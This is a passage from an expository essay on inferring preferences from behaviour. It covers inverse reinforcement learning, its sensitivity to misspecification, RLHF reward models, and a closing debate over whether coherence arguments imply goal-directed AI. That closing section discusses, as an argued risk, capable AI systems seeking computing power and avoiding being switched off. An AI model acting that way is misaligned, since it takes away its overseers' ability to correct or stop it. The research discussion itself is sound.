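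Counting running time as well would penalise the greedy planner only if it evaluates the indicator reward separately for each action. Comparing three actions that way runs Nora's whole policy three times, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can find the policy there and run it once. The indifferent planner doesn't need the repeated runs either.

Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that these pairs can be combined. For example, a combined pair could describe Nora as acting by rote on weekdays, with a reward of 0, and as greedily pursuing a reward for doing exactly what she does at weekends. This splits the complexity between the planner and the reward, but the pair is no more sensible than the others.

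### Why it matters more than in physics

The construction seems to prove too much. In physics, too, a law such as "events happen in the order in which they do happen" fits every observation and takes little more code than the observations themselves, but physicists don't conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers part of this objection. It describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but a physicist can make the same predictions with either. Evidence also can't distinguish between two accounts of Nora that predict the same behaviour, but the results will be very different depending on which account's reward a machine maximises.

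A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. A machine might infer that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would prefer not to need it. It might equally infer that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because the person would seek out more after trying it. Both theories predict the same behaviour when each is paired with a suitable model of irrationality.

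The reply is incomplete, because physicists also use their theories to work out what would happen under conditions that never arise, and the degenerate law is no use for that. They too rely on simplicity to choose a theory that extends to new cases. But a policy already covers every situation in its environment, so two pairs with the same policy imply the same actions by Nora in all of those situations. They differ only on which of her actions serve her.

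### Agreement about other people's mistakes

People judge one another's mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Most of Nora's friends would say she is wasting her money. Their agreement is puzzling if the problem is as hard as the theorem suggests.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people as well as machines. Nora's friends must therefore share assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions, mentioned earlier, specify what rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Broome's requirements of indifference play a similar role in the dispute over outcomes.

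One such assumption is that people's statements about their own wishes are usually sincere and correct. If Nora says every month that she means to start going, her friends take this as evidence that staying at home is a lapse. Within the framework, though, talking is another action. Her words and payments would fit equally well if she were rational and enjoyed both being a member and saying that she will go next week. To reject that explanation, her friends have to assume, reasonably, that people don't generally say such things for fun.

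Their agreement shows that they share assumptions, but not that those assumptions are correct. The differences Miller found suggest that another group of friends might agree just as firmly on something else.

Looking inside the agent could supply a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand in a poker game against Bob and calls when he bets very confidently. Perhaps she wants his money, and her algorithm estimates the winner from the cards and calls if she is likely to win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by losing, and her algorithm estimates the winner from Bob's manner and calls if she is likely to lose. His confidence would then have led her to think he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the algorithm that produces it is different.

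Someone reading an agent's algorithm could tell a mistake from an unusual preference only if they knew what the algorithm's variables represent. A variable named "probability of winning" might stand for something else, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

### Planners that are roughly right

Suppose the observer accepts some normative assumptions and chooses a planner that is close to the true one. Skalse and Abate worked out when the inferred reward is then also close to the true reward. In their analysis, $g$ is the planner that produces the behaviour and $f$ is the one the observer assumes. The observer finds a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. They ask how far $R_h$ can be from $R^*$.

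Assuming a perfect agent is the most fragile choice, since Skalse and Abate found that this model cannot guarantee the right answer if it is misspecified in any way. The softmax and Boltzmann-rational models are robust to a wrong noise level, but to no other error if the observer needs the correct ranking of all policies. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often.

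Nora's planner doesn't meet that condition. Suppose she pays and stays at home in 90% of months, goes in 5% and cancels in 5%. If each month is a separate decision, an observer who assumes random noise with $\lambda=1$ will conclude that paying and staying at home is worth $\log(0.90/0.05)\approx 2.89$ more to her than either alternative. If her rewards are those in the first row of the table, it is the worst of the three. The observer mistakes her regular error for a preference because random noise can account only for occasional errors.

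Small errors in other parts of the model can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a very wrong reward. The cause is potential shaping. Suppose being fit at the end of a month is worth 5 to someone. Add 900 to her reward for each month she ends fit and subtract 1,000 for each month she begins fit. At a discount factor of 0.9 the two changes cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether they are part of her reward. If her real discount factor is 0.91, next month's subtraction is worth 910 now, so the changes reduce her reward by 10 for every month she ends fit. That outweighs the 5 she gains from being fit, so a machine that adopted this reward and used the correct factor would keep her unfit.

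With larger payments, the same thing happens for a difference of 0.001 or less. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale where 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and on this scale no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. They prove the same for an error in the transition probabilities, where the ambiguity comes from redistributing rewards over next states.

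These are worst cases, and values of 900 and 1,000 are odd in a reward function where fitness is worth 5. An algorithm that prefers small rewards would leave them out. But Skalse and Abate found that this preference can't restore the guarantee for every possible true reward, because the algorithm would then misread someone whose true reward did contain the large values. Restricting which reward functions people are assumed to have might work, but it adds another normative assumption because, as Skalse and Abate point out, the true reward must be among those permitted.

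A third result is that, under any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent. For example, someone with a very slight preference for cancelling might cancel 50.1% of the time, and an observer who recorded 49.9% would infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the problem arises only for rewards very close to zero, which one could exclude by setting a minimum size.

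Skalse and Abate's theorems about the discount factor cover planners that discount exponentially, by the same proportion at every step. There is extensive evidence that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, which is roughly what Nora's present bias does. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the same sensitivity affects planners who discount this way.

### Early attempts to learn the biases

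Researchers first tried to account for bias by building a list of specific biases into the planner. In papers from 2015 and 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who plan only a short way ahead or discount the future steeply, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. This works if the true bias is on the list. An observer whose list included present bias could reach the first row of the table, but only because the list left out a planner that picks the worst option.

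In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it. They learned the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in starting with a noisily rational planner and letting it adapt to a person's systematic errors. The starting point then serves as a normative assumption, since it makes a mostly rational planner more likely than a mostly perverse one.

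In 2021 Lawrence Chan and colleagues ran experiments with many models of bias from behavioural psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan's team confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but found that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the theorems, which concern the worst reward that fits the behaviour rather than the one an algorithm typically returns.

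### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A new gym member may not yet know whether she enjoys exercise, and her first months will include visits she later regrets. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches such a learner and estimates her reward at every step. The learner finds out the reward of each action she takes, while the observer sees only the actions.

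Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, who may make any mistakes as long as her average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero. Suppose her total loss after $T$ steps is at most $f(T)$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The observer can then predict a reward of 1 for whatever she did last and 0 for everything else. Acting on that prediction means copying her one step late, which gives a total loss of at most $1+f(T)$. The 1 covers the first step, when there is nothing to copy. They extend the guarantee to several states by copying her last action in each one.

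The prediction is again an indicator reward. It identifies a good action but doesn't show why she takes it or how much she would mind doing something else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Suppose a member stays at home every day. She is a no-regret learner if staying at home is worth 1 and going is worth 0, and also if both are worth 0.5. As points on a plane, these two rewards are about 0.71 apart. Any estimate must therefore be at least 0.35 from one of them every day, and the total error grows in proportion to the number of days. The same example shows that no method can predict how often a noisy version of her would go.

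The second kind of learner makes softmax choices based on her current estimate of the rewards, and her estimate converges to the truth. As with the softmax cat, the observer can infer the size of her mistakes from their frequency, so he counts how often she has taken each action and takes logarithms. If her total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster, like $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so his average error per step shrinks towards zero.

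This guarantee holds only after she has tried every action, and it is weak if she takes some of them very rarely. It also requires the observer to know how noisy her choices are, and it fixes the sum of the rewards because the observer can't infer an added constant from her choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that good methods exist for matching her eventual choice probabilities or her best action, but they have not proved it.

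| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| Softmax choice probabilities | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward, up to a constant | Impossible in general | Guaranteed |

When there are several states, the last row concerns the values of actions rather than their immediate rewards, so the ambiguity that exists even with a known planner remains.

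Both models assume that a person's mistakes fade and that her later behaviour is the better guide to what she wants. If a gym member cancels after two months without a visit, they treat the cancellation as evidence of her real preference and the earlier payments as errors she has learned to avoid. But she may have enjoyed being a member until the feeling wore off. If Nora's present bias never fades, she will keep paying, and an observer who assumes that she learns from experience will become steadily more certain that she likes being a member.

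## Learning human values from behaviour

Suppose a household robot learns to clear up after dinner by watching Ines for 40 evenings. On 20 evenings she has soup left over. She puts it in the fridge 18 times, but twice she leaves it on the counter overnight because the phone rings. On the other 20 evenings she has bread left over. She leaves it on the counter 18 times, because bread goes stale in the fridge, and twice she puts it in the fridge without thinking. Before the robot can take over, someone has to decide which evenings count as the same outcome.

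### Too fine and too coarse

If the full history of each evening counts as a separate outcome, the indicator reward gives 1 for whatever Ines did and 0 for anything else. A robot that maximises this reward copies even her mistakes. If she forgets to put the soup away when the phone rings, the robot leaves it out too, even though the phone doesn't distract it. The robot can't improve on her, because no behaviour scores higher than hers.

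On the 41st evening, the robot can't even copy her. A history of forty evenings is new to it, so the reward it has learned so far assigns no number to anything it might do. To get guidance from the past, the robot must treat some evenings as alike.

At the other extreme, the only outcomes are "leftovers in the fridge" and "leftovers on the counter". Ines chose each 20 times. If the robot models her as a softmax agent, it will mistake the difference between soup and bread for noise and conclude that she doesn't care where leftovers go. In fact, she cares where both the soup and the bread go.

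Omitting a feature from the description of outcomes can also make the robot infer a value the person doesn't hold. Suppose Ines serves bread only when her daughter visits, and the robot records who is at the table but not what they eat. It sees her use the fridge on 90% of evenings alone and 10% of evenings with her daughter. With $\lambda=1$, it infers that the fridge is worth $\log 9\approx 2.20$ more to her than the counter when she is alone, and 2.20 less when her daughter is there. This fits all 40 evenings as well as the true explanation, which is that her choice depends on the food. If her daughter then visits on an evening with soup, the robot wrongly leaves the soup on the counter.

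The robot does better with a description that records the food and where it goes. It learns that soup belongs in the fridge and bread on the counter, and it treats the four lapses as noise. It puts the soup away even when the phone rings, although Ines did not. To deal with fish, it needs a description that includes a property fish shares with soup, such as going off overnight.

But perhaps Ines left the soup out on purpose on the two evenings when the phone rang, because it was still too hot for the fridge. In that case, a robot that puts it away is overruling her. We can't tell from the record, because the phone rang both times she left the soup out.

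### Who chooses the description

Most robots that learn from demonstrations learn only how to weight features that somebody else has chosen. Merker, Walker and Bobu (*Robots That Know What to Ask*, 2026) taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They chose four features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and a person. In one experiment they added four irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, and used the language model GPT-5.2 to select which of the eight to keep. They instructed the model to keep a feature only if a typical person would clearly consider it necessary for the task.

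That test resembles Broome's rule, with a language model judging what it is reasonable to mind. The test could exclude something that a particular owner minds very much.

Chatbot developers choose how finely to describe outcomes when they decide what goes into a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function to these comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model is often a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. An outcome is then a prompt together with a response. This describes the text in fine detail but leaves out everything else, so the same response to the same prompt gets the same reward whoever reads it.

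When raters compare two responses to the same prompt, their choices reveal only the difference in reward between the responses. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both rewards leaves that difference unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't show whether people would rather be asking for recipes or for legal advice.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that asking people for the best of three options can reveal how their preferences for different options are correlated, while comparisons of two options can't. Suppose raters see a short, a medium and a long reply, and half of them prefer replies as short as possible while the other half prefer them as long as possible. The vote on any two of the replies splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. But when raters choose among all three, nobody picks the medium reply, whereas raters answering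 at random would pick it a third of the time.

### Why routes are an easy case

A fixed description of outcomes can work very well. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports how researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. In August 2026, Rawat and Rust knew of no larger published application of IRL.

Google's researchers described each road segment by its expected travel time, length, surface, speed limit and other fixed properties. Their largest model also has a separate number for every segment, with 360 million parameters in total. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly. The learned reward produced 15.9% more correct routes for cars, and 24.1% more for mopeds and other two-wheelers, than choosing the fastest route after adjusting for hand-set penalties. For cars worldwide,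 the share of correct routes rose from about 43% to about 50%.

Much of the gain came from giving each road segment its own number. In nine test cities, a neural network that used only the road properties raised the share for cars from 42.7% to 46.3%, and adding the segment numbers raised it to 50.3%. This describes the roads in fine detail, but the same segments recur in millions of trips, and the training method pushes unnecessary numbers towards zero. The reward also can't depend on who is driving or which roads they have already taken.

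One of these numbers helps predict what drivers do but doesn't measure what they want. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which nobody ever closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave that segment a large bonus to make up for the mistake in the map. If someone corrected the map but kept the bonus, the model would probably send too many drivers that way.

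Routes are an easy case for several reasons:

- The traveller states the destination, so only the way there has to be inferred.
- The map shows where each turn leads.
- Millions of people make similar choices, and most of them are reasonably good at it.
- A poor suggestion usually costs a few minutes.

Models are also scored on how well they match travellers' routes, so a model that shares travellers' bad habits can still score well. The researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, so the data may leave out drivers who took a longer route for the view. The remaining trips came from people who had navigation switched on, some of whom were presumably following Google's own suggestions. Even in route choice, preferences are partly local, since models trained in one region did worse in others.

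### Preferences that depend on something hidden

Reward models for chatbots have a harder task because much of what affects the raters' answers is missing from the input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this missing information "hidden context". It can be the rater's identity or mood, the day of the week, or the instructions for judging responses.

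They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to a poor student and −1 to any other student, because it wastes their attention. If 20% of users are poor, including it is worth $0.2\times 10-0.8\times 1=1.2$ on average. But 80% of users prefer a response without it, so the reward model learns to score responses without it higher.

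Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what the reward model learns in general. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which raters prefer response $a$ to response $b$. With unlimited data and every pair of responses equally likely to come up, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b\in A}p(a,b),$$

where $A$ is the set of responses. A response's score is its average chance of beating another one, so strength of feeling doesn't count.

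The ranking can also depend on which other responses are in the set. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses $a,b,c$ from best to worst, and 40% rank them $b,c,a$. If the data compare only $a$ and $b$, then $a$ wins with 60%. If $c$ is included, $a$ beats the other two responses 60% of the time on average, but $b$ averages 70%, because it beats $a$ 40% of the time and always beats $c$. The learned reward then ranks $b$ first. This reversal violates the contraction condition, as Sen's guest did when choosing cake, although every rater satisfies it.

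One remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without any prior information about it. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

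However, ordinary comparisons don't determine the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying every average reward and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. It proposes also asking raters whether each response meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one. If the standards are 0 and 1 on the reward scale, and 84% of raters say that a response meets the first and 50% the second, the only bell curve that fits has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The two standards fix the scale, as anchor actions do in economics.

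The latest result concerns what disagreement between raters means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider anonymous raters who must choose one of two responses. If the votes split evenly, there are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation for an even split | If the same rater answers twice | If raters may abstain | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
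| Each rater has only a fleeting preference | Answers differ half the time | Nobody abstains | Treat the disagreement as noise |
| Half the raters firmly prefer each response | Answers never differ | Nobody abstains | Adapt to each user |
| Nobody prefers either response | Answers differ half the time | Everybody abstains | Ask for more information |

Asking the same rater twice picks out the second explanation, and letting raters abstain picks out the third. Only the two together distinguish all three. In general, let $\mu$ be the average direction of preference, from $-1$ to 1, $\alpha$ the share of answers that would be abstentions, and $\tau$ the amount of lasting disagreement between raters. Forced choices determine $\mu$, but they allow every combination that satisfies

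$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

If 70% of answers favour the first response, $\mu$ is 0.4 and the share of hidden abstentions could be anything from 0 to 0.6. To find $\tau$, one takes the rate at which two different raters disagree, subtracts the rate at which one rater disagrees with herself, and doubles the result.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data that they generated from their own assumptions. One assumption is that a rater's first answer does not influence her second. A rater who repeated her first answer to seem consistent would look as if she had a firm preference.

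Other recent papers look for hidden influences or try to adjust for them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' working conditions may systematically affect what they reward, and proposes ways to test this. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies how to infer a new person's reward from a few comparisons. It allows people to weight features differently, but uses the same list of features for everyone.

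### Robots that ask

Merker and colleagues' coffee robot has a similar problem. Someone guiding the arm may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. Perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to her, or perhaps she wasn't paying attention to it. They write the probability of a path $\xi$ as

$$P(\xi)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(\xi)\Big),$$

where $\phi_i(\xi)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she gives it while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the path, so indifference and inattention look the same. This is a small case of the ambiguity between planners and rewards.

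Merker and colleagues first look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, using simulations to judge how much variation is normal. The robot then says which feature it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to that feature and less to the others.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The robot requested new demonstrations in three ways: with no comment, after showing the path it would currently take, or after naming the feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale where the range of possible rewards is 1. The other two made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016. Without the change in weights, naming the feature also made the reward worse, and with the same change in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.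 Naming the feature seems to have helped mainly by letting the robot's learning algorithm account for what the person was attending to.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, asks people only to compare two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features and discards what it inferred about neglected ones, then chooses the comparisons that will teach it most about the neglected features. In simulation, this beat a standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with another 12 people, better-chosen questions and explanations each improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

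However, telling people what to attend to can hide how they would trade one feature against another. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the results got worse after more questions. Someone who looks only at the distance to the laptop reveals nothing about how much she would let the cup tilt to increase that distance.

In both studies with people, the experimenters told participants what to care about and gave the robot the right feature to ask about. This let them measure success, but it left out the hardest part of the problem, which is finding the right feature. If the robot's diagnosis is wrong, it asks about the wrong feature, and it never asks about one that isn't on its list. A kitchen robot with "the phone rang" on its list might ask Ines about those two evenings, but it wouldn't ask about the temperature of the soup unless someone had included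 that too.

### Longer lists of motives

Researchers can also start with a larger set of possible descriptions and use data to choose between them. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study how people value other people's payoffs. In their experiments, a chooser picks between two options that each pay both her and a stranger, with each amount drawn at random from 1 to 5.

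Many earlier experiments had people divide a fixed sum, which makes it hard to tell generosity from dislike of inequality. Someone who chooses 3 each over 5 for herself and 1 for the stranger may have either motive. A choice between 3 each and 3 for herself with 5 for the stranger would separate the two. Stanley and colleagues warn that if a utility function has no term for generosity, generosity will be mistaken for dislike of inequality, a false value like the household robot's.

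Researchers compared 526 utility functions and selected one with seven parameters after penalising complexity. Most people gave reliably positive weight to a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead of the stranger more than being behind.

Participants also predicted other people's choices. At first they correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but wrongly thought that people would mind being behind more than being ahead. A machine that took its assumptions about human motives from common opinion would make the same mistake. The experiments are also deliberately limited to who ends up with what, and exclude manners, intentions and reputation. Even the best of the 526 functions therefore cannot represent a guest's reasons for leaving the last apple.

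Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with named values instead of physical features. Their method uses behaviour and comparisons to learn a reward function for each value, which represents what that value means in a given setting, and the weight each agent gives it. An agent's overall reward is the weighted sum $\sum_i w_iR_i$.

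They tested the method in two simulations, one about firefighters and one about drivers in a road network based on Shanghai's. Learning what the values meant was especially difficult in the firefighter simulation. In the driver simulation, the difficulty was that the values were correlated. If the safest road were always the quickest, a driver's choice of route would not show whether they cared about safety or speed. The values also have to be named, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe methods for getting the names from texts, experiments or conversations with the people affected.

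### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption behind all this work that preferences adequately represent human values. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may not be able to put those values on a single scale. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts. Expected utility theory can't make up for this because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

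Ines leaves bread on the counter because it goes stale in the fridge. A reward function learned from her behaviour may include her preference for the counter but not the reason for it. If she bought a kind of bread that kept better in the fridge, she would know at once to put it there, but a robot using the learned reward would have to watch her for several more weeks to learn the change.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that raters who compare two chatbot responses are usually judging which is better by some standard, not revealing what they want for themselves. It adds that developers collect these judgements at a single point in time, so a deployed model keeps optimising for old judgements while its users and the world change.

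Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. Developers would then interpret disagreement between raters differently, because two raters with the same tastes might disagree about what makes a good answer.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. In one of the exceptions, a 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, OpenAI acknowledged that the preferences came from "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

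The figure of 82% partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. All 94 came from a search for papers that cited at least one of four well-known papers, most of them about learning from human preferences. The readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even so, it is striking that most of the papers name no group, because the group implicitly decides which differences between outcomes matter.

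A defender of learning from behaviour can accept much of this criticism and reply that a machine can learn from speech and social norms as well as choices. Each source has different flaws. Ines's choices include lapses, her instructions leave out whatever she takes for granted, and general rules about food don't cover her tastes. Far fewer explanations fit all three sources than fit her choices alone.

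Suppose a kitchen robot sees a woman leave soup out of the fridge whenever the phone rings. Her choices fit the theory that she wants soup to spoil whenever the phone rings. But the next morning she complains that she forgot it again, and most people think cooked food belongs in the fridge. To keep the theory, the robot would have to suppose that her complaint is insincere and that she disagrees with nearly everyone else about storing food. That is possible, but the robot can reasonably ignore the possibility.

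Like Nora's friends, the robot has to assume that people are mostly sincere and mostly want what the norms protect. These assumptions are reasonable when the subject is soup, but less safe where norms are disputed or unjust, or where people have reason to hide what they want.

### Whether speech escapes the problem

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have applied the softmax rule to sentences as well as to actions and comparisons. Under this rule, the more useful a person expects a statement to be, the more likely she is to make it. To interpret the statement, the listener therefore has to know what she is trying to achieve. Suppose Sen's guest declines the last apple and adds that she isn't hungry. Her words are as ambiguous as her choice, because she may have no appetite or may be saying so to put her host at ease.

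Words also raise the question of how finely to describe outcomes. If Ines tells the robot to put the leftovers away, the robot has to work out whether bread counts as leftovers and whether the bread bin counts as away. Suppose she has used "leftovers" only for soup and stew. The word might mean cooked food, food in pots or food from evenings without her daughter. All three meanings fit the way she has used it, just as several rewards fitted her behaviour.

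But speech can provide evidence that choices can't. Ines can tell the robot what to do with fish before she has cooked any. She can answer questions like the one Dreier put to Maurice, about options that nobody could offer her. She can also point out a difference that the designers overlooked. If the robot asks about the two evenings when the phone rang, and she replies that the soup was too hot for the fridge, temperature can go on the list. The robot will then have to find out how hot is too hot, but it can ask her that too.

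## Inferring the goals of AI systems

The kitchen robot can mostly trust Ines when she explains why she left the soup out. An AI system's statements about its goals are harder to trust, because developers train these systems to give answers that score well. Some researchers have therefore tried to work out from general principles what goals capable AI systems will pursue, and others to measure those goals from behaviour. Both groups have to decide what counts as an outcome.

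### The coherence argument

Maurice made three trades, paid £30 and ended up with the trip he started with. He followed a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation is certain to do better. Coherence arguments aim to show that any agent who breaks the axioms of expected utility theory follows a strategy of this kind. Some writers on AI risk have drawn a conclusion about machines from this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

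1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy.
2. Highly capable AI systems won't follow dominated strategies, so they will maximise expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals, in the sense that it consistently does whatever makes certain results more likely.
4. Highly capable systems that pursue goals are dangerous if their goals differ from ours.

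In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility doesn't imply pursuing goals. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches in a fixed pattern maximises expected utility under a reward function that gives 1 for that pattern and 0 for anything else. But it gathers no resources and does nothing to avoid breaking down, so it doesn't pursue a goal in any sense that should worry us.

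If outcomes are whole histories, capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, but so does the twitching robot, and so does everything else. No behaviour could reveal a dominated strategy either. In Grace's example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home may have wanted exactly that sequence, so her behaviour doesn't show that she fell for a money pump. The claim that maximisers pursue goals is then false, because the robot maximises expected utility without pursuing a goal. Counting the twitching as a goal would save that claim, but the claim about danger would then fail, because plenty of behaviour is harmless.

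The claim that maximisers pursue goals is more convincing if outcomes are things like money, or the state of the world next year. But the coherence theorems allow preferences about anything, so they don't imply that an AI system will care only about outcomes like these. Shah later said that Dreier's work on practical preferences had already made essentially the whole technical point.

Shah also explained in a comment on his post that a utility function is useful because it can describe an agent's choices compactly, which lets an observer predict choices they haven't seen. If there are 100 outcomes, a complete list of the agent's choices between pairs has 4,950 entries, while a utility function needs only 100 numbers. But if every choice has its own pair of outcomes, 4,950 choices involve 9,900 outcomes, and the utility function is longer than the list.

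Shah does expect people to build AI systems that pursue goals, but he thinks the reasons for expecting this have to come from outside the theorems.

### Replies to Shah

Ronny Fernandez, replying in late 2019, accepts that every system maximises some utility function, but proposes that a system pursues goals if treating it as a maximiser is the best way to predict it. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would predict the robot. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose the action whose consequences ranked highest under a utility function favouring twitching would be longer and no more accurate. A good chess program's moves are usually easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than us will be like the chess program, and that we should expect them to seek computing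 power and avoid being switched off.

This use of simplicity avoids the difficulty raised by Nora's case, because Fernandez asks only whether a utility function helps to predict a system, not whether it captures what the system really wants. Shah objected that the test is too broad, since many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, yet needn't fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that the definition should cover harmless things such as mice, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the maximiser in our best model of it becomes more powerful. That is reasonable, but it makes his prediction about intelligent systems a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

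Grace objects that Shah's argument is about logical implication, when probability is what matters. Coherence could make dangerous behaviour much more likely without ruling out any harmless behaviour. She also argues that a system can look coherent from outside despite internal conflict. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

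Her example of a machine is a digital assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. It now pays $1 more than it did at first, for classes it can't use. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence, but its internal workings may favour both saving money and better memberships, and weigh them differently each time. In that case the assistant, or its owner, has a reason to change how it decides, and its behaviour will change as a result.

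Grace expects such changes to make systems pursue goals more effectively, because a system that sometimes works towards a result and sometimes against it wastes effort. She also expects a system's preferences to stay close to its original ones. If it is undecided about whether a red ball is worth ten or fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades.

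How outcomes are divided still matters here. Grace grants that a system faces no internal pressure to change if it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, because for that system a red ball on a Tuesday is a different outcome. But pressure could come from an owner who doesn't care what day it is. If she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the system buys her one for $15 on Tuesday, together they have wasted money.

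So Grace's prediction relies on AI systems starting out with fairly ordinary concerns, such as money, points and clicks, which she thinks is likely. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Shah had criticised, answered in a comment in the mid-2020s. His example is a system that, like Maurice, pays to trade apples, bananas and cherries in a circle. He argues that training based on later results will give this system a lower score, and that evolution does much the same to animals. Training would eliminate an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, though one can imagine a system that has it.

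Steven Byrnes replied in the same discussion that this argument is valid but has an extra premise, that the agent cares about results. Yudkowsky's remarks about training support that premise, but the coherence theorems do not. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about results, and thinks that current training methods and competition between developers both make this more likely. But he knows of no proof that they must, and he considers the lack of proof important for anyone trying to make such systems safe.

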